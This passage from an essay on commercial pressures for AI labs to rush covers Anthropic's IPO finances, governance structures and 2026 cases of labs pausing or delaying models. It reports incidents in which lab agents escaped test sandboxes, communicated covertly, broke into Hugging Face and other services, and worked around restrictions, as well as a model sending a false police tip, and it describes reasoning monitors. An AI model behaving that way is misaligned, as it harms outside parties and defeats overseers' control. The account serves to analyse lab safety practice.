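Startups often give their staff shares, or options to buy shares later at a fixed price. Options work somewhat like limited liability, because holders gain when the share price rises but don't have to use them when it falls. But employees often have most of their wealth in one company, so they have more reason than a venture fund to fear its failure.

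Anthropic shows how large the sums can be. It went public on 19 November 2026, and its staff could sell 10% of their shares that day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). The shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offering price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), worth about $23 billion at the closing price.

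All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. If the share price fell by a tenth, each would lose about $2.3 billion, but less than $500 million of that would come from the shares they plan to keep. The pledge weakens their personal motive to rush, but a financial motive remains, because a founder who wants to fund a charity also prefers a high share price.

People whose savings depend on a launch have a reason to accept a weak argument that the launch is safe. Owning shares doesn't determine what they think, though, since many of the 1,200 lab employees who asked for help with pacing in July 2026 presumably own some.

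### Does being first pay?

Much of the pressure to rush comes from the belief that the first company to enter a market will keep it. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery describe three ways this can happen. The pioneer may stay ahead technically through experience or patents, it may buy up scarce resources, and its customers may find it expensive or annoying to switch.

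All three advantages apply to AI to some extent. A lab learns from its users, it can reserve chips and data centres before its rivals do, and a customer who has built software around one model has to retest it before switching to another. But Lieberman and Montgomery also explain why latecomers often win. Copying costs less than inventing, later companies can see what customers want, and a change in technology can make the pioneer's investments worthless.

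Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis's *Pioneer Advantage* (1993) used old newspapers and other records from the time to trace 50 kinds of product. It found that 47% of pioneers had failed, and that pioneers on average held only 10% of their market. The companies that led their markets early on did much better than the pioneers, and had entered an average of 13 years after them. Chux, for example, sold disposable nappies decades before Pampers. Earlier research had found that pioneers did very well, but much of it relied on surveys of surviving companies, a problem that using historical records avoided.

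Most of these were consumer goods, and 13 years is a very long time in AI, so the study is only indirect evidence about the labs. The evidence on AI customers is mixed. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed business users in mid-2025 and found that only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same one. But it estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on models had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 25%, and that Anthropic had overtaken it with 32%. Both can be true in a very fast-growing market. Existing customers mostly stay, but most of the money comes from new customers and new uses, and it goes to whichever model is best at the time.

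Anthropic's results in the third quarter of 2026 are consistent with this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz attributes the company's slower growth mainly to a period when its models were less useful than its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of its Opus model, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. But Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in three months.

A lab that falls behind loses sales, but it can win customers later with a better model, as Anthropic did. Being early is therefore a weaker advantage than people usually assume when they say a lab must not be late. Labs also benefit from being ahead at every moment, which may be why none of them feels secure.

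### What the labs earn and owe

Anthropic has had to publish much more about its finances since it applied to sell shares to the public. The figures below come from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
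| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to computing capacity it bought at short notice, which is much more expensive than capacity bought under long contracts. Its expenses also include $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity, and it would have made a profit without that expense. Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of its convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares).

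Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it earns. It has $895.4 billion in commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The total excludes a further $150–175 billion in expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

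Comparable figures for OpenAI are more than a year older. The Information reported that OpenAI took in $4.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2025 and had an operating loss of $7.8 billion. That November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected annualized revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of the year, and put the company's spending commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Those commitments were about 70 times OpenAI's expected yearly revenue, while Anthropic's are about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The dates are too far apart to tell which company is stronger now, but both have bet on enormous growth.

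The risk of running out of money is not what makes Anthropic hurry, since a three-month delay would not bankrupt it. It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, and its public offering then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Even if its revenue stopped growing and the whole $70 billion came on top of what it already spends, the September money alone would last about two years.

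The later commitments put more pressure on the company. Anthropic will owe more than $800 billion after the first year, whether or not it has a good new model to sell. Long contracts make computing power cheaper, but they also make any future slowdown more expensive. A lab can honestly say that it can't afford to wait long, but it is still responsible for signing the contracts that put it in that position.

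### A product that loses value while it waits

A delay also gives competitors time to make the same thing more cheaply. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks falls about 13-fold a year. If the fall is steady, the share of the original cost that remains after three and six months is

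$$13^{-3/12}\approx 53\%,\qquad 13^{-6/12}\approx 28\%.$$

Suppose the cheapest AI that can review a long contract well costs $100 per contract today, and a lab has just finished a model that can do the job for $60. If the lab releases the model now, it can charge much less than its competitors. After three months, competitors will charge about $53, so the lab will have lost its advantage. After six months, they will charge about $28, and unless the lab's model has been improved, it will be more than twice as expensive as theirs.

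A 47% fall in the cost of a capability doesn't mean a 47% fall in revenue, so a delay of a few months may not destroy most of a model's commercial value, even though these figures seem to suggest it would. Customers often pay for the best model available rather than the cheapest one that reaches last year's standard, and they use AI for more things when prices fall. The delayed lab can use many of the same methods as its rivals to cut its own costs, and it can keep improving the model during testing. The 13-fold figure is also an average over different benchmarks, and the cost of the work a particular customer wants may fall much faster or more slowly.

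Nolan reports that discounts and lower prices on new models reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That was about 5% of its second-quarter revenue, and growth in use more than made up for it.

Anthropic avoids a collapse in prices partly by constantly replacing its products. More than 80% of its revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*. This means that an old model can't support the company for long once rivals have better ones. Anthropic wouldn't necessarily lose 80% of its revenue if it released nothing for six months, because many of those customers moved from an older Claude model and would have stayed with it for a while.

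Anthropic's growth gives a rough estimate of what a single delay could cost. The company earned $5.4 billion more in the third quarter than in the second. If holding back a model had wiped out all of that growth, Anthropic would have lost an amount equal to less than 4% of the money it had available, plus any later earnings from customers who chose a competitor and stayed there. That is a lot of money, but a company could choose to give it up.

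### Structures meant to resist investors

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to prevent investors from insisting on profit alone. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must legally weigh a public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors must also consider everyone the company's conduct materially affects.

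This gives managers a defence if they delay a profitable model, but it hardly forces them to delay it. Delaware law, which governs both companies, lets directors strike almost any reasonable balance. If they strike it badly, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over it, not people harmed by a model.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect a majority of its board. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. In principle, they could choose directors willing to hold back a model at great expense. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to overseeing a company but not to overseeing AI safety, and that the founders can overrule it if the employees side with them.

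The founders hold most of the remaining power. A company they own will hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, no matter how many of their other shares the founders give away. Anthropic warns buyers of its public shares that they will generally be unable to affect the result of any vote.

So shareholders can't vote to make Anthropic hurry, but the founders may want to hurry anyway. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If the founders agree, protecting them from investors does little to slow them down.

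OpenAI's arrangement is more explicit about releases. Since October 2025 a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed the company's directors and owned about a quarter of its shares. The attorney general of Delaware, who negotiated the terms, announced that the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power could counter commercial pressure, but at the time almost the same people sat on both boards, and the foundation gains financially when the company does.

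Investors can also press for a change in the company's structure. In June 2026 a critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, OpenAI might well ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Anthropic's investors seem to have accepted its structure without much trouble. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some might pay less because of its public benefit status. The shares' 17% rise on the first day doesn't rule that out, since the banks might have set the price lower for that reason. But the record sale shows that plenty of investors were willing to buy without control.

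Under these structures, a board may be able to stop a launch, but nobody can know whether it would until a delay is expensive and the danger is uncertain.

### Courts, insurers and customers

The threat of damages should make a company more careful, and it works best when the company is rich and the harm is moderate. Anthropic and OpenAI could both pay large damages to the families of people harmed by a chatbot. In the example, a company with more than 145 to lose chose to wait, and a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars has much more to lose than a startup.

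A lab still couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that covid would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If a lab's model helped someone start an epidemic that costly, all the money Anthropic had available in September would cover less than 1% of the damage.

Insurance can in theory close some of the gap. If the startup in the example had to insure against the full 200 of harm, a fair premium for rushing would be 10. Rushing would then be worth only 7.25 to the owners, so they would wait. The insurer could also inspect the company's safeguards and charge careless companies more. But a judgment-proof company won't buy enough cover unless someone requires it to, and to set the right premium the insurer has to know that the risk is 5% rather than 0.5%.

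Insurance may not be available for the largest harms. Anthropic warns investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

Customers can punish some kinds of haste more quickly than a court can. A bank that uses AI to write software will pay extra for a model that makes fewer mistakes, and it can compare models before choosing one. Anthropic's difficulties with Opus suggest that a disappointing release can hurt a lab about as much as a late one. But customers mostly pay for reliability in their own work. A model could work perfectly for the bank and also be very good at helping someone else hack into hospitals, and the bank would have no reason to switch.

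### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic and OpenAI both set out to go public in 2026, which would let anyone buy their shares on an exchange and require them to publish their results every quarter. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) describes them as racing to list first and win an early advantage with investors.

The listing gave Anthropic a great deal of money, which makes it easier to survive a delay, but it also gave the company a share price that changes every day. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares. If the price falls, staff lose wealth on paper and may leave, and Anthropic has to sell a larger stake to raise the next few billion dollars. Dina reports that the investment firm Needham recommended the stock at the outset with a target of $150, more than 50% above the first day's closing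 price. Expectations like that are hard to meet without regularly releasing new models.

However, going public may make companies behave better. In *Taming Unicorns* (2022), Wansley points out that some very valuable private startups concealed serious misconduct for years. Nobody could easily trade their shares, so analysts, journalists and investors who bet on falling prices had little to gain from exposing them. Once a company is public, someone can make money by discovering that its safety tests are worse than it claims. Shareholders can also sue if it has misled them.

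The offering has already led Anthropic to make some unusually frank statements. It devotes about 94 of its filing's roughly 300 pages to risks, and tells investors that people inside and outside the company fear that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also reports that its models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work from within. Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so the company may become worse at measuring how well aligned they are. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already got around them.

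Companies list risks partly as a legal precaution, because investors who have read a warning will find it harder to sue later. The list is therefore weak evidence that the company will act on those risks. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. Its warnings are extraordinary compared with those in other companies' filings, but mild compared with the opinion of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

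The bigger limitation is that these rules exist to protect investors. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. A share price can reflect the risk of a lawsuit or a lost customer, but it can reflect little of the risk of extinction, because an investor couldn't protect herself by selling Anthropic's shares when all her other investments would become worthless too.

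Investors may even count caution as a risk. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns them that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also repeats in the filing that it will not slow down alone.

When an AI company lists on the stock market, the gains from speed also spread to people who have never thought about how fast AI should be released. Axios estimated in the summer of 2026, before Anthropic's shares were on sale, that roughly 40% of the American stock market depended on hopes for AI, and many people own those shares through their pensions. A government that slowed the labs down would reduce the value of its own voters' savings, at least for a while, to protect them from a disaster that most of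 them have never seen.

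## What have AI companies done when safety and speed conflicted?

Despite these reasons to hurry, AI companies have sometimes held a model back, and in 2026 OpenAI twice stopped part of its training. Companies have also cut tests short to meet a launch date. These decisions are better evidence of how cautious companies can be while competing than what the companies say about it.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4o

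In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs of English. It released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI lost little by the delay of nearly nine months, because it had no product to sell. The delay may also have achieved little, because in August two graduate students published their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000 worth of free computing.

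Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It used the model for safety research instead of selling it, partly because it did not want to speed up the AI race. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to The Atlantic, OpenAI's managers had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and gave their staff about two weeks to release one. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, later said the directors learned of the launch from Twitter. Within two months ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, about a year after training it.

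Anthropic's restraint did not slow OpenAI down, and rumours about Anthropic's model may have sped OpenAI up. OpenAI could not have known that Anthropic meant to wait.

Google had been working on a chatbot since at least 2021 but had kept it from the public, partly because false answers could damage its reputation. Three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. According to Bloomberg, a manager then overruled staff who had judged that Bard was not ready, and Google opened it to users in March.

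OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. It unveiled GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual conference. According to a Washington Post report cited by The Verge, an unnamed OpenAI representative admitted that the company had compressed the safety review into one week and called this "not the best way to do it". A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners". In April 2025, The Decoder cited new reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times wrote that some testers now had only days.

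Later that month, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. Some expert testers had thought the new version seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in trials liked it. The company withdrew the update within days and admitted that releasing it had been the wrong decision. Looking into the testers' doubts would have delayed a minor update by perhaps a week or two.

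### What the companies promise if rivals do not follow

A safety framework is supposed to settle conflicts between safety and speed before anyone has a launch date to meet. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since revised their frameworks to take competitors into account.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism.

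The promise about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because once one company has released a dangerous model, a similar model from OpenAI adds less to the total danger. The first careless release therefore makes the next one easier to justify. Glover's chemical weapons scientist reasoned in the same way. But OpenAI can use the clause only after a rival has released something, so fear of falling behind isn't enough.

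Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, was stricter. The company said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic says the old policy applied whether or not other developers did the same. In February 2026, it removed that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

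Anthropic now says of its recommendations for the whole industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to follow them only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too. Whatever its rivals do, it will maintain its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse, publish reports on the risks of its models, and publicly set itself safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but it no longer has a duty to pause, as it once did.

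Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update so far. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and some now think no lab's safety promises are worth anything. In Anthropic's defence, a company that has decided not to pause alone should say so, because governments might otherwise rely on a promise it won't keep. But the old promise was most useful when caution was hard, and that was the situation that made Anthropic drop it.

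A smaller revision in May 2025 shows another weakness of such policies. Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. The company called the revision minor, but the timing suggests that it fitted the standard to what it could achieve by the launch.

Anthropic may soon cross one of the thresholds in its present policy. The threshold covers AI that doubles the rate of AI progress, if automated research plausibly explains much of the doubling. METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving comes close to that description. If Anthropic crosses the threshold, it promises to keep full records of its internal AI development, assess its models' alignment systematically and publish what it finds, but it doesn't have to stop unless it also has a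 significant lead.

### Holding back Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos on general sale because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It used Mythos to help protect important systems instead.

Anthropic gave up whatever revenue it would have earned by selling Mythos to the public. Its total revenue still more than doubled in the quarter that began that month. It might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, but a lab whose other models are selling well can evidently afford to hold one back.

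According to Axios, the announcement also jolted the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry, which no American government had done before. A lab that quietly kept the model to itself would not have had this influence.

Anthropic acted here before anyone was harmed, and no rule required it to wait. But the harm was easy to foresee and explain because Anthropic could point to specific flaws in specific software, so its decision is weaker evidence of what a lab would do about a danger its own staff disagreed about.

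### The warnings before the break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July followed nearly two months of warning signs. In late May a team at OpenAI noticed that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, both of which should have been impossible. According to OpenAI, the staff who handled the next incident did not realise what this meant. In early July the agents' activity made an internal service fail. Security staff repaired it, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July agents were online again.

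OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion. By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI found that the agents had also got into accounts on four other services.

The agents mostly discussed test questions that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. OpenAI thinks its training rewarded models for finding shortcuts and did not adequately teach them to give up. But some agents declined to take part, writing that the activity was unethical.

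OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for dangerous plans, but used it only for the work it considered riskiest, which did not include the tests in question. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run a model.

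OpenAI doesn't say that it left the tests unmonitored to save time or money, but the lack of monitoring is probably typical of how companies come to put speed ahead of safety. Staff could risk an attack on another business without deciding to, by restarting some tests after a repair and reserving a fairly expensive precaution for work that seemed more dangerous.

### The first pause

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also locked away the prototype responsible and moved staff from other work to security and alignment. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, but smaller runs and product work continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company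 had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

As a result of the pause, OpenAI isolated its test environments more thoroughly and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. If the monitoring system raises a serious alert, staff now have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the work. This rule gives OpenAI a trigger for very short pauses, which it did not have in May.

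OpenAI says all this came at great cost but gives no figure. Outside experts told Fortune that the investigation's computing power alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI had expected that by the end of 2025 it would be earning $15 million in revenue in less than seven hours. Staff time and delayed research presumably cost much more.

### The delay to Astra

While the first pause was still affecting its research, OpenAI also slowed work on another model, Astra. Astra had nothing to do with the break-in, but it did extremely well in hacking tests. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its framework. A model at this level can, for example, attack many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI paused all internal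 work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of concerns about cyber capabilities. OpenAI was also keeping a promise. Forlini reports that its framework required it to pause development at this threshold while it worked out further protections.

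But the pause was only partial, and OpenAI decided for itself when the protections were good enough. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and declared it safe enough to release. Astra was on sale by 11 September, so the delay after the first warning lasted at most five weeks. Nobody outside the company can say how much of that time was added to the original schedule, because OpenAI had never announced a launch date.

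OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests where people tried to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model already on sale. OpenAI also ran both models, without their usual safeguards, through a simulation of the test that had led to the break-in. Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. If these results carry over to real use, the delay was worthwhile. But during the delay, OpenAI's customers were using Sol, which behaved worse in these tests, though it was a weaker hacker and had safeguards that the simulation left out.

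OpenAI released Astra in stages. Ordinary customers got it with strict limits on hacking, and OpenAI planned to give Astra's full abilities to a small group of testers and then to more people who defend computer systems. The company warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

Demand did not fall noticeably. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that customers used Astra so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power loses less by delaying a product, because it couldn't have served every customer anyway.

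Astra is the clearest case of a written threshold affecting a lab's behaviour. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, so different rules may apply to its next Critical model.

### The second pause

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August under the new security rules, then paused again four weeks later. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the second pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet in September. The improvements from the first pause had not been enough to prevent that access.

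The announcement on 25 September came hours after OpenAI disclosed a different set of incidents, in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites over the summer. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. In another, they found keys for getting data from the Department of Education, though they collected only public information. The research group Transluce said agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to break into the department's website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company added that it expected to pause again.

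OpenAI resumed frontier training on 23 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced systems, and that it now barred internet access during frontier training. OpenAI had also set its strongest models to attack the new barriers. According to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the weaknesses they found included new routes to the internet and ways of communicating between tasks that were supposed to be separate.

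The second pause lasted four weeks, twice as long as the one in the summer, although the incident that prompted it was much less serious. OpenAI also reacted much sooner than it had to the signs in May. This suggests that it had learned something from the Hugging Face incident, or at least that another embarrassment would have been more damaging.

OpenAI set the conditions for resuming, did the work and announced the result. It had no agreed way to show outsiders that the conditions had been met. This is better than a pause with no conditions, but it lacked the independent judge that Anthropic thinks a pause needs to be credible.

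*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later statement that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI gave no figure, and it had a reason to emphasize this because it was arguing at the time for shared limits on all labs. But the claim is plausible, since Epoch AI's estimates imply that the price of a given AI capability falls by about 18% in four weeks.

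### Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot

Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, lost track of their agents. After the Hugging Face break-in, both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Meta blamed its incident on a mistake by an outside testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

Anthropic disclosed further incidents on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, one of Anthropic's smaller models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam but called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

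Anthropic judged the overall impact to be minimal, but it disconnected all its internal evaluations from the live internet. This response was narrower than OpenAI's because it didn't stop training. It probably makes the evaluations safer but slightly less informative. A lab that wants to know how a model behaves on the real internet now has to build a convincing imitation, and models have become better at recognising imitations.

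The Chinese lab Moonshot had a harder problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it planned to publish the model's parameters and could not recall them afterwards. According to The Next Web, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before the release on 23 October, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up less than a fifth of the improvement and still released a model that was far better at hacking.

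Moonshot's decision still matters because many people assume that Chinese labs will sacrifice nothing for safety, and the company made its model worse at something customers might have paid for. But it delayed the model only briefly, if at all. It also published the parameters on 4 November, so anyone who has them can try to train the missing skills back in.

### Did companies slow down before harm or after it?

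| Decision | Reason | How long | Had anyone come to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI holds back GPT-2, 2019 | Fear of spam and fake news | Nearly nine months | No |
| Anthropic holds back the first Claude, 2022 | Safety research, and fear of speeding up the race | About a year | No |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, April 2026 | Skill at finding software flaws | Unclear | No |
| OpenAI's first pause, July 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks, and at least four for the largest run | Yes |
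| OpenAI delays Astra, August 2026 | Skill at hacking | Five weeks at most | Not from Astra |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | Research model reached the internet | Four weeks | No serious damage reported |
| Anthropic takes evaluations offline, October 2026 | Claude's actions on real websites | Unclear | Yes, though minor |
| Moonshot removes cyberattack material, October 2026 | Fear of misuse | Little or no delay | No |

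Companies have held back releases before anyone was harmed, but they have stopped training or testing only after something went wrong. One reason may be that someone has to approve each release, so people look for problems beforehand, whereas training continues until someone interrupts it. That person then has to explain why expensive computers are idle. A lab that holds back a release can also keep using the model internally, so it loses some sales but can continue its research.

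For the dangers that worry Christiano most, such as a model escaping the lab's control during training, a lab would have to stop before the first serious incident. In 2026 OpenAI had nearly two months of warnings but stopped only after the incident. The second pause was closer to what Christiano wants, because it followed an escape that seems to have done little damage.

Delays have also become shorter. The early ones lasted most of a year, while OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted weeks. Competition is one likely reason. But a month's delay matters more when models improve this quickly, and the later delays were for specific repairs, whereas Anthropic held back the first Claude without a list of things to fix.

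It is hard to find a case in which a short delay gave rivals a lasting advantage. OpenAI's first pause and the delay to Astra both fell in the third quarter of 2026, but Anthropic's growth slowed that quarter, partly because customers liked Astra better once it arrived. The second pause may have been more expensive because it held up unreleased OpenAI models, and its effect on sales would appear only later.

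The first Claude is the best evidence that a delay can hurt a company commercially. OpenAI came to dominate the chatbot market while Anthropic waited, and ChatGPT remained much better known for years. Yet by mid-2025 businesses were spending more on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's, according to Menlo Ventures. Anthropic was able to compete even after a year's delay in a very young market, although it had investors willing to support it in the meantime.

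The labs' claim that none of them can slow down alone could be true only of long delays. In July, Axios described an industry consensus that no single lab could stop by itself. By then, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the break-in had forced the company to pause its training. OpenAI survived that pause and a longer one in the autumn. No frontier lab has stopped for six months or a year since the race became so intense, so these cases can't show what would happen if one did.

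They may also give too favourable a picture. Companies announce their own pauses, often with a long account of what they learned, but the public usually hears about a hurried safety review only when an employee talks to a journalist. The late-May warnings at OpenAI became public because the break-in led to an investigation. If the agents hadn't got into Hugging Face, OpenAI might never have told anyone that it had restarted the tests.

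## What would let AI companies slow down together?

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted weeks, and no frontier lab has offered to stop for much longer by itself. But the heads of several labs have said they want everyone to slow down together. For that they would need five things:

1. a measure of progress, so that everyone means the same thing by "slower"
2. a limit on that measure, with conditions for raising it
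3. a way to check that each lab keeps to the limit
4. a consequence for any lab that breaks it
5. a legal way to agree, because competition law generally forbids rivals from deciding together to produce less.

An agreement to slow down can fail if it lacks one necessary part, such as a way to check compliance. Suppose three labs promise to devote less computing power to making their models more capable, but nobody can see what their computers are doing. Each lab is as tempted to cheat as before, and also has to wonder whether the other two are already cheating.

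### The calls for a joint slowdown

In its June essay, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. It wanted well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to confirm that the others had stopped. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that this was a market leader publicly offering to halt work on its most lucrative products. But the offer depended on a verification system that did not exist, and Anthropic left the conditions open for others to help settle.

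The lab employees who signed Pacing the Frontier (2026) in July wanted the US government to back work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. This made the statement easier to sign for people who disagreed about how urgent the danger was.

The list of names may matter more than the request. It includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division. If the race is a stag hunt, in which each lab would rather wait if the others wait too, a lab has less reason to race once it learns that its rivals also want the option of waiting. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at a smaller lab, hoped the companies would start designing the tools before the government got involved.

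The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgments Gan used, had already described a slowdown in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In one ending, the leading American lab races on and loses control of its AI. In another, the lab slows down, and the US government forces its rivals to sell it most of their computing power. The United States and China later agree to install chips that reveal tampering and run only the AI systems their treaty allows. The chips would make it possible to check compliance, and a lab that broke the rules would lose its computers. This arrangement would also concentrate an alarming amount of power, and the group did not present this ending as a recommendation.

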